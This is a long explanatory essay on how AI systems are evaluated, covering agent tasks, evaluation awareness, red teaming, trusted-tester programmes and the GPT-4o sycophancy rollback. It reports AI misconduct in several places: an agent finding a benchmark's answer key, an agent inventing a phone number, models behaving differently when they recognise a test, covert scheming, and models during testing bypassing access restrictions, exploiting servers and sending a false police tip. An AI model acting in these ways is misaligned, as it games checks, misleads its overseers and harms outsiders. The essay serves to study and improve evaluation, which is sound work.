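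Evaluators can start with the requests people actually make and then find a way to score them, even if that requires a model judge and paid experts to check it. They should also read the failed replies. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes this manual error analysis as possibly the most important activity in evaluation, and teams often skip it in favour of ready-made metrics. For the paracetamol question, an hour of reading replies might reveal that a model gives the right interval but never mentions the daily maximum, which no multiple-choice score would have recorded.

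## Agent tasks, live environments and models that recognise tests

A program can mark a written answer from the text alone. An agent also edits files, sends messages and fills in forms, so an evaluator has to check what it did as well as what it wrote. Evaluators can make these tests more like actual use, without recruiting participants, by giving the agent working software, longer jobs, live websites or real users' past conversations.

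### An agent task, step by step

Suppose a clinic is considering an agent to manage its appointments, and one test task is to move a child's check-up to the first free slot after 3 p.m. on Thursday. The evaluator first builds the environment, a sandboxed copy of the clinic's booking system filled with invented patients. The evaluator must reset this copy to the same starting state before every attempt, or the check-up would already have been moved when the second attempt began. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* counts this starting state as part of the input, along with the wording of the task and the tools.

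The tools might be a few functions that search the calendar, book and cancel, or a screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent that does well with the functions may still struggle to use the clinic's web page. In a May 2026 survey of long agent tasks, Kapoor and colleagues report that the tasks agents could manage by looking at a screen were ten to a hundred times shorter than those they could manage in text.

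The evaluator also sets a budget of time, steps, tokens or money, and an agent that runs out of it fails the task. A low score on a small budget may only mean the agent was slow. Cost also affects which agent to choose. If one agent succeeds 30% of the time at $2 an attempt and another succeeds 80% of the time at $10, the first costs $6.67 per success and the second $12.50. The first is the better choice if the clinic can spot failures and try again, but not if a failed attempt deletes someone else's appointment.

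When the agent stops, a program checks whether the booking system shows the check-up at its new time. The program must require only what the instructions specified. If it also requires a confirmation message they never mentioned, it measures whether the agent can guess what the evaluator had in mind. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* gives the example of a task that leaves out a file path the grader later relies on.

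The evaluator then reads the log, which records each action, its result and often the model's written reasoning. The evaluator might find that the 3:15 slot was taken and that the agent cancelled another child's appointment to free it. A check of only the first child's appointment would count this as a pass. Evaluators can rarely read everything, because the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, as Kapoor and colleagues note. They use other models to search the logs, but those models may miss some problems.

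Finally, the agent repeats the task, because its choices vary from one attempt to the next. The same average can hide very different agents. Suppose two agents each average 70% on 100 tasks, with five independent attempts at each task:

| Agent | Average | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of success on every task | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| Always succeeds on 70 tasks, never on the other 30 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

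Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. The clinic would probably prefer the second agent, because its staff can learn which requests to handle themselves. The first agent is more useful to someone who can discard failed attempts without consequence, such as a mathematician with a proof checker or an attacker looking for a way into a network.

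### Why benchmarks can overstate or understate ability

If a task is precise enough to grade automatically, developers can also train models on it. Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers' reinforcement learning increasingly resembles benchmarks, and that Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a training platform. Even if the test items stay secret, a model can therefore improve more at the kind of task in a benchmark than at the work the benchmark is meant to represent. A sandbox also leaves out much of what makes real work difficult, such as parents changing their minds halfway through, which doesn't happen in the clinic's test.

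An agent with web access may find a test's answers online. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model noticed the questions were oddly specific, guessed which benchmark they came from, located the answer key and used it. Finding the key took research skill, but the score did not measure how well the model could answer such questions without it.

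Test scores can also understate an agent's abilities, for more mundane reasons. An agent that can do a job may score zero because a website required proof that it was human, limited its requests or had a button that didn't respond. A person could clear these obstacles in one run but not in hundreds. Limited budgets are another reason. An Anthropic experiment in which a team of agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns code in the language C into machine instructions) cost about $20,000, and few evaluators could pay for hundreds of such runs.

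Kapoor and colleagues add that a benchmark's average is the wrong measure for some purposes. A government preparing for new AI abilities needs to know the most an agent can do with ample money and help, because abilities that are rare and expensive now may soon be common. Better scoring, such as having software maintainers judge whether they would accept an agent's code, can make a benchmark more valid, but it doesn't show the most an agent can do.

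### Open-world evaluations and the iPhone app

The clearest case of an open-world evaluation is a single job that would take a person days or weeks, carried out among live users or services. Humans may help with incidental obstacles, and the verdict is based mainly on the logs. Kapoor and colleagues classify an evaluation by its overall pattern across these five dimensions, so no single dimension is decisive. The C compiler counts as an open-world evaluation although the agents worked in a sandbox. Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in Firefox does not, although the setting was real, because the main aim was to fix the flaws rather than to learn what the agents could do.

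In their own trial, the researchers asked an agent to publish an iPhone app. The app could be simple because they were more interested in Apple's submission process than in programming. The agent had to obtain certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy online, answer compliance questions and deal with Apple's reviewers. It used Claude Opus 4.6, which has since been superseded, and a harness called OpenClaw that gave it wide control over a virtual Mac. Setting up the machine and accounts took the researchers about eight hours and $50. They also ran two rehearsals, stopping both before submission to avoid adding to Apple's queue.

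In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in five times, but Apple's rules or a software crash made four of these unavoidable. The one avoidable intervention came when the agent lost track of the login details the researchers had given it and asked for help. It then found a stored key and carried on, so the researchers blamed its memory rather than its ability to log in.

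The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and submission and the rest on checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, passed the checks to subagents and shortened its notes, which cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, from a range reserved for fiction, instead of asking the researchers for one. They noticed only when they reviewed the logs. They had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing and a badly formatted screenshot, so Apple's approval was not a strict test of quality. Because the reviewers raised no substantive objections, the trial did not show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

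### What a single run can establish

A single run is weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds at a task. If the agent succeeds on its only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Single runs are also unreliable for ranking agents. If one agent succeeds 80% of the time and another 50%, a single run of each puts the better agent ahead only 40% of the time. They tie 50% of the time, and the worse agent comes out ahead the remaining 10%.

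Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method can't cleanly rank models and that one success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. They reply that a single success can show that something is possible, and that a large sample is needed only to estimate average performance. They recommend that evaluators who can do more runs also report the success rate for a given budget, or pass@k over many attempts.

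Whether that is enough depends on the decision. An app store worried about automated spam mainly needs to know whether an agent can get an app approved, because even an unreliable agent could be a problem. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, at $25 an attempt, each approved app would cost $250, plus the cost of checking on the queue. The researchers notified Apple of the risk four weeks before publishing. A company that wants to leave an agent in charge of its releases needs the success rate, which one run can't provide. A single run also shows whether an agent has the ability only if it succeeds, since an agent that fails once may lack the ability or may have had a poor harness or bad luck.

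A success can also be hard to interpret if nobody defined success in advance. The C compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics compared the result with what a competent compiler engineer would have produced. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to state which capability they are testing and what would follow from a successful run. They also recommend publishing the logs, as they did, so that outsiders who can't reproduce the run can still check the analysis. Repeating the task a year later wouldn't give a clean comparison, because the internet would by then contain more information that could help the agent, possibly including accounts of the first trial.

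### How evaluators detect that a model recognises a test

Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was taking part in an evaluation, partly because they expected a capable model to work that out anyway. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it is easiest to detect when the model mentions it in its reply or written reasoning. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the developer's published account of the model's tests and safety) reports such remarks in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

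A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has looked for this with natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into readable text. The translations suggested that the model recognised a test on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1%. That low figure is reassuring because it suggests the method doesn't find suspicion everywhere. The 9% and the 26% come from different tests, so we can't use the gap between them to estimate how much awareness goes unspoken.

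Outside evaluators usually can't examine a model's internal activity, but they can present the same task in two ways, one that looks like a test and one that resembles ordinary use, and compare the model's behaviour. They can also remove suspected cues, such as an implausibly neat scenario, to see which ones matter. A difference in behaviour doesn't prove that the model recognised the test, because it may be responding only to the phrasing. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, found a 24-point gap in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, depending on whether users phrased their prompts as questions.

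The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they introduced reasoning about evaluation. Because they altered the reasoning themselves, they could separate its effect from other differences between transcripts. They also found that training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, reduced covert actions but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models noticing the tests.

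Developers have drawn different conclusions from such evidence for different models. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, because the model often said it was being tested. The tests used many variants of just three extreme scenarios, involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In a passage of the system card that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic says it expected the model to have recognised the scenarios even when it didn't say so.

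According to the brokerage Upstox, Anthropic found that when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, this had a "moderate effect" on its alignment-related behaviour, generally making it more compliant. Anthropic still concluded that evaluation awareness was not hiding important problems, citing better tests, interpretability tools and the model's behaviour in pilot deployments. In its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also judged that the model was not good enough at deceiving to invalidate the evidence. Anthropic was judging its own products in both cases, but it relied on several kinds of evidence, whereas the withheld Haiku results depended on three scenarios that the model could recognise.

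### What recognition does to the claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the problem as the difference between a behaviour's rate under test-like conditions and its rate under conditions that resemble ordinary use:

evaluation differential = rate in tests - rate in use

They prove that an overall average can't show this difference. Suppose half the prompts in an evaluation look like tests and half look like ordinary use. One model misbehaves on none of the first half and 20% of the second, while another misbehaves on 10% of each. Both have an overall rate of 10%, but the first model will misbehave twice as often in ordinary use. Adding more prompts of the same two kinds makes the average more precise but still doesn't show the difference.

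The amount of silent awareness matters a great deal. Suppose covert actions appear in 2% of test transcripts and the model never takes them when it recognises a test. If it recognises 9% of the tests, its rate in the remaining transcripts is 2.2%, and the evaluator can almost ignore the problem. If it recognises 80%, its rate in the remaining transcripts is 10%.

Test recognition weakens some claims more than others. If a model completes a task, it can do that task, whether or not it knew it was being tested. This was another reason Kapoor and colleagues felt able to tell their agent about the test. The evaluator still has to read the log to see how the model succeeded, as the BrowseComp case shows. A claim about how often a model does something is weaker, because the rate may differ in use. A claim that a harmful behaviour stays below some limit can therefore turn out to be false. Vishwarupe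 and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of tests, against a safety limit of 10%. If other evidence suggests that the rate is 20 percentage points higher in use, the rate in use would be 25% and the model would fail.

Estimating the difference requires a version of the task that believably imitates ordinary use, and some tasks have no such version. An elaborate blackmail plot, for example, may exist only as a test. In such cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave the claim about real use undetermined.

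### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can make a test look like ordinary use by building it from real conversations, as OpenAI does in what it calls production evaluations. The evaluator takes users' past conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off just before one of the model's replies. The new model writes the next reply from there. Another model or a person then checks that reply for a particular fault, such as a false claim to have looked something up.

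If a parent asked about paracetamol in a hurried message with two spelling mistakes and no mention of the child's weight, the new model gets exactly that message. Such prompts contain fewer signs of a test, which fits the low rate of recognition Anthropic found in real conversations. Some signs may remain, because a different model wrote the earlier replies and the new one may notice that they don't sound like its own.

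Evaluators can also use replays to estimate how common a fault will be after release, if the sample represents the conversations the new model will have. Measuring rare faults requires large samples. If evaluators replay 10,000 conversations and find no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, or 300 per million conversations.

The main limitation of a replay is that the user can't respond. If the new model asks for the child's weight, the old transcript contains no answer, because the parent was replying to something else. A replay therefore tests one reply at a time and can miss faults that develop over a long exchange. An evaluator could continue the conversation with a simulated user, but the conversation would no longer be real. Agent tasks are even harder to replay, because the files, websites and accounts have usually changed, and repeating an action such as sending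 an email could affect real people. The evaluator has to reconstruct or simulate the original environment, which can again let the model recognise that it is being tested.

Past conversations also reflect what people asked of an older model, so they rarely test abilities that only the new model has. Serious misuse may be too rare to appear in the sample. Privacy is another limit, because a detailed account of an illness can identify its writer even without a name. If evaluators exclude such conversations, or those of users who object to this use of their data, the sample becomes less representative.

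### Harm to people outside the test

When an agent is tested on the live internet, its mistakes can reach people who never agreed to take part. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents in AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes more serious cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around restrictions on data access, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

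One of the actions was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Anthropic had already disconnected some of its riskiest cybersecurity tests from the internet. It then suspended internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring would stop such behaviour. In many of the cases, Anthropic had given Claude ambiguous or impossible tasks. A badly designed task can therefore lead to unwanted actions as well as a misleading score, because an agent that can't finish the job as intended may look for another way.

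Other incidents came to light earlier in the year. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes models from both OpenAI and Anthropic reaching real systems during safety tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included a further incident from January. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which Claude reviewed more closely, found no others as severe.

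Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for partners who test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, state which targets and actions are allowed, and run a monitor that can stop the exercise. The instructions should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox is misconfigured, the second statement is false, and a model that believes the statement may assume it is in a test, treat real systems as simulated and act more recklessly.

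Cutting off the internet protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic. Evaluators can copy websites or have another model simulate tool responses, but a copy may lack the awkward details of the original, and its inconsistencies may reveal to the model that it is being tested. If a task needs a live service, evaluators can require a person to approve any step that would affect others. In the iPhone trial, a person had to start the last step, the public release, because Apple requires it, but nobody had to approve the form with the invented phone number. Kapoor and colleagues now recommend a second agent that watches the first and flags such actions as they happen.

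## Red teams and trusted testers before release

A fixed set of tasks covers only what its authors thought of, so developers also invite people to use an unreleased system and report what goes wrong. Red teamers try to make the system fail or break its rules, while trusted testers mostly use it for their own work. Neither method assigns access at random, so the results can't show how much the system changed people's performance or how well typical users would do with it.

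### Who red teams a system and what they do

The term "red team" comes from war games. According to Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta's *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. Cybersecurity teams later borrowed the idea, attacking their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. AI developers then adopted the practice, and in 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

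The developer of a health chatbot might recruit pharmacists, who can spot subtle errors and know which wrong doses are dangerous. A crowd of volunteers knows less about medicine, but its members speak more languages, have more varied habits and phrase questions in more ways. In automated red teaming, one model writes the attacks and another judges the replies. This is cheap enough to repeat after every change to the chatbot, but the attacks are often variations on known ones.

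A red team can also be very small. Five staff at NORC, a research organisation, tested a health-information assistant for people who care for older adults before any study participants used it (NORC, *THIA Red-Teaming Summary*, 2026). The team included public health researchers and non-technical staff. Five colleagues can't represent the full range of carers, but they can catch obvious failures before carers see them.

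Human red teamers can change their approach in response to what the system does. Google DeepMind's raters did this with Google's Gemini family of models and found unsafe behaviour specific to Gemini, according to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024). The work can expose raters to disturbing material, so a company committee reviewed the plans beforehand. Protections for raters included special training, the right to opt out, limits on hours and a living wage.

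### NIST's instructions to red teamers

According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, five organisations submitted seven applications to NIST's ARIA pilot, and one of the red teamers' tasks was to make an application reveal the plot of a television series. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, explain that this proxy lets NIST study how people extract protected information without using any that could hurt someone. In the other two tasks, red teamers tried to get recipes containing ingredients the user had ruled out, and travel advice that was confidently false.

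Red teamers could also succeed at the television task by making the application withhold information it was supposed to give, so an application could not pass by refusing every question.

Afterwards, each red teamer filled in a questionnaire about how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort it took on a scale of one to five, and whether it was obvious when the application had broken a rule. The questionnaire also covered their strategy and any harmful output unrelated to the task, so they could report problems that NIST hadn't anticipated.

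The plan left the verdict on each attack to trained assessors, since red teamers may be too generous to their own attacks. The assessors could not always tell whether an application had violated its rules. Of the 964 uncalibrated labels NIST reports across all three levels of the pilot, 111 were "unable to determine". Of the definite yes-or-no labels, 29% were for a violation, compared with 18% of the calibrated labels.

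The proxies limit what the results can show about real dangers, because developers train models heavily to withhold instructions for weapons but rarely to withhold the ending of a sitcom. An application that gives away the ending may still protect dangerous information well, and one that withholds the ending may not.

### Why a count of successful attacks is not a failure rate

An attack success rate can be far above or far below the rate of failure in ordinary use. Suppose a red team makes 200 attempts to get the health chatbot to recommend an unsafe dose, and 30 succeed. The attack success rate is 15%, but the share of parents who would get unsafe advice may be different, because the red team chose requests that were likely to cause trouble. If one conversation in 10,000 were hostile, and hostile users succeeded as often as the red team, a million conversations would contain only 15 successful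 attacks. Ordinary parents might get unsafe advice much more often than that for reasons the red team never explored, such as giving the child's weight in pounds when the chatbot assumes kilograms.

Attack success rates can also be hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a rate has a clear meaning only if the evaluator specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue and what conditions they work under. They liken some published comparisons to a medical study that compares a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. Both rates may be correct, but comparing them doesn't show which treatment is better.

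A red team's success rate depends heavily on how many times it tries for each harmful goal. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a team that tries once per goal will achieve about 1% of its goals. A team that tries 100 times per goal, and counts a goal as achieved if any attempt works, will achieve about 63%. Repeated attempts magnify grading errors in the same way. If a system never fails but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its replies as failures, the second team will still report success on about 63% of its goals.

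Evaluators could use the same attacks, number of attempts and judge for every system they compare. However, attacks developed against one model may work poorly on another simply because they suit the first model's quirks. If red teamers instead adapt their attacks to each model, a fair comparison requires similar skill and effort each time, which is difficult to verify.

How much effort a red team should make depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends testing the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. If the budget is too small, testers can miss attacks that a well-resourced group would find, while results from too large a budget can overstate the danger. The UK AI Security Institute's experts found one method that got around GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cybersecurity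 requests supplied by OpenAI. A discovery like this proves that safeguards can fail, but if a red team finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on the team's skill, access and time.

### Development and assurance evaluations

A red team's findings reduce risk only if someone acts on them. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is only for show unless organisations follow up. They recommend tracking each problem, ranking it by risk, fixing it and checking that the fix hasn't caused a new one.

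Once developers have trained a chatbot on the prompts that exposed a problem, those prompts alone can't show whether the fix works on others. Suppose the red team hands over 40 prompts that lead the chatbot to give an unsafe dose, the developers train it on them, and it then answers all 40 safely. It may have learned to avoid giving unsafe doses in general, or only in response to those 40 prompts. If it fails on 10 of 40 new prompts of the same kind, the developers will know that the fix was incomplete.

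Weidinger and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind separates development evaluations from assurance evaluations. The team building a model uses development evaluations to improve it, and can run them as often as it likes. Assurance evaluations inform the decision to release the model, and they use prompts that the development team can't see. Hiding the prompts guards against contamination and stops developers from tuning the model to the test, deliberately or not.

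The same testing method can serve development or assurance, depending on how a company uses it. Red teaming in the middle of training is a development evaluation if its findings go straight to the developers. A new red team that examines the finished model can provide assurance if the developers have not seen its attacks before.

Google DeepMind's assurance evaluations are run by its own employees. The senior experts on its Responsibility and Safety Council are also employees. The council reviews the company's work on ethical and safety grounds, and it met before the first Gemini release to learn how to interpret the evaluation results. Outside organisations also tested Gemini Ultra, the largest model in that release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments complement internal ones and are particularly valuable in specialised or classified areas where a developer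 lacks data or expertise.

### How trusted-tester programmes work

A trusted-tester programme is usually one step in a staged release, in which a developer gives access to successively larger groups. In February 2025, Google announced one for its AI co-scientist, a system of several agents that proposes, debates and ranks scientific hypotheses (*We're launching a new AI system for scientists*, 2025). According to R&D World, scientists applied through an online form, and those accepted could use the system through its own interface or connect it to their software.

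The programme came well before general access. In May 2026, 15 months after that announcement, Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) described work with researchers from more than 100 institutions. It said that individual researchers could register for access, which would roll out over the following weeks. Companies including Bayer Crop Science had been trying a separate business version. Dorfman and Brenner's *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (2026) reports that Google was also offering another research tool, Computational Discovery, to trusted testers at the time.

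*Gemini for Science*, by Kohli and Matias, describes a community of testers, from PhD students to Nobel laureates, who try Google's systems on complex real problems. The announcement doesn't give the number of testers, the questions they answered or the faults they reported. Google DeepMind describes one safety change, which it made after evaluations of possible misuse, including for chemical and biological weapons. It added filters that flag unethical research goals and limit unsafe information, but it doesn't attribute them to the testers.

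OpenAI has also invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access. In *Early access for safety testing*, the company asked them to build new evaluations or controlled demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. OpenAI told applicants that the program would not replace its formal safety testing or red teaming. Researchers were largely free to choose their own questions, which helps find unexpected problems but makes the results hard to combine.

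OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a narrower kind of testing called "subject-matter expert probing", which aims to judge what the model can do. It distinguishes this from red teaming, which tries to break a particular safeguard. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model, then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The novice scores are expert opinions, and an expert may overlook a step that a beginner would find impossible, so measuring how much novices are actually helped requires a trial with novices.

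The same people can be both early users and red teamers. OpenAI reports that early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the team at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation understand how the system was built, and that the team later red teamed the released product.

Trusted-tester programmes are easy to confuse with usability studies, expert reviews and A/B tests. In a trusted-tester programme, the developer of the health chatbot might lend it to a few clinics for a month and ask the staff what went wrong. In a usability study, researchers would watch parents attempt set tasks and note where the screen or the wording confused them. In an expert review, pharmacists would grade the chatbot's replies, perhaps without using the product. In an A/B test, the developer would randomly give ordinary users one of two versions and compare measures such as their ratings. Random assignment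 is an advantage of the A/B test, but the test compares one version with another, so it can't show whether parents are better off with the chatbot than without it.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which put a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to practical use while Anthropic was still learning what the model could do. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it to organisations that could use it to fix their own software. *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, as well as more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

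Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the model's rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. The newer model may not account for all of that increase, because the two searches covered different versions of the browser and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

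Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and here it published the results of checking the model's work. The model rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical. By the time of the update, people had checked 1,752 of these:

| Result of the check | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not a valid vulnerability | 165 | 9.4% |

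The model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overstated its severity. Anthropic estimates that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings will turn out to be high or critical, assuming the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. The figures also can't show how many flaws the model missed, because nobody knows how many there were. A benchmark with planted flaws can measure that, although planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

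The programme also led Anthropic to conclude that checking and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, a problem that a bug-finding benchmark would not have revealed. Anthropic estimates that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the open-source software's maintainers, of which 75 had been patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The figure of 75 is probably unfairly low, because the update came early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before publishing it.

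Anthropic changed the programme in response, moving its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and required each to meet security standards before getting access. General release had to wait for stronger safeguards against misuse. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced access to the successor model for users of the company's Claude Security product.

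Access to a model can stay restricted after testing ends. Linford reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026) that in November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all paying customers but kept its less guarded counterpart, Mythos 5.2, for vetted groups. For the most dangerous capabilities, a staged release may therefore never reach a point where everyone gets the same model.

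### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what each kind of test had shown before the release.

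The automated tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, but none of the tests required for launch specifically measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. The only warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who talk to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

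OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had tested well because a few people felt vaguely uneasy about it. It gave most weight to the users' positive response and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

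The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests used the same kind of ratings, along with users' preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to win approval is likely to score well on approval, even if its advice has become worse. Google DeepMind guards against a similar problem by hiding the prompts in its assurance evaluations from developers, but that would not have helped here because the measure itself was flawed.

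OpenAI said afterwards that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models early. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

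The case shows that testers can notice problems that don't appear in the numbers, but it doesn't show how often their doubts are justified. If testers feel uneasy about every update, their unease is little help in deciding which to stop. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but in its account it doesn't report what testers thought of the others. A developer could learn how much weight to give such warnings by recording them before each launch and checking later which proved right.

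### What invited testers miss and what they find

People who apply for early access are probably more enthusiastic and more skilled than most eventual users. A scientist who volunteers to test a hypothesis generator may check its suggestions more carefully than a hurried student would. Glasswing's partners were chosen for the importance of their software, and many have large security teams. A small charity using the same model might not be able to tell real flaws from false alarms.

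Testers may also see a different system from the one the public gets. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early versions and the final launch candidates. Access to the final version matters because changes can interact. Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial by itself, so someone who tested them separately could easily have approved them all. Testers who have access for only a few days may also fail to notice that a chatbot gradually makes its users more dependent on it.

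Confidentiality makes the results hard for outsiders to assess. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. These treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved reports by organisations including METR and Apollo Research. One excerpt allows researchers to publish results from the publicly released version without approval, and lifts most other restrictions after two years. But a tester who finds a serious fault in an early version may be unable to discuss it while people are deciding whether to trust the released one.

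OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time, and a tester who relies on early access has a reason to avoid a public dispute. Readers also can't tell whether the published reports are typical, because they don't know how many went unpublished.

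Developers have security reasons for limiting testers' access. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, one of its outside testing partners, had misconfigured a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, giving the models access to the public internet. Stricter controls can prevent such accidents, but they slow independent testing and restrict what testers can try.

Despite these faults, invited people can find problems with a test that a model's score wouldn't reveal. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained them so that it could estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside experts to review the method rather than repeat the experiment, which few of them had the resources to do. OpenAI changed the retraining on their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected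 the rest. This is a better record than most tester programmes leave, because outsiders can see what the reviewers changed.

Once a tester has found a fault, the developer can write an automated test for it and run it on every later version, as OpenAI committed to doing for sycophancy. The developer can also replay a sample of ordinary users' conversations to find out how common the fault is among them.

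## Trials of persuasion, manipulation and deception

A trusted tester may report that a chatbot seems pushy, but only a randomised trial can show whether it changes people's minds. Suppose the health chatbot's owner has a deal with a maker of branded paracetamol syrup, and the chatbot steers parents towards the brand although a cheaper generic syrup contains the same drug at the same strength. A trial could measure how many parents choose the brand because of the chatbot.

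### The parts of a trial

Most trials of this kind recruit participants through crowd-working websites such as Prolific, which pay people to take part in research. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited UK adults this way for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. They turned away people who failed a short writing test, and the rest read a consent form explaining that they might talk to an AI model.

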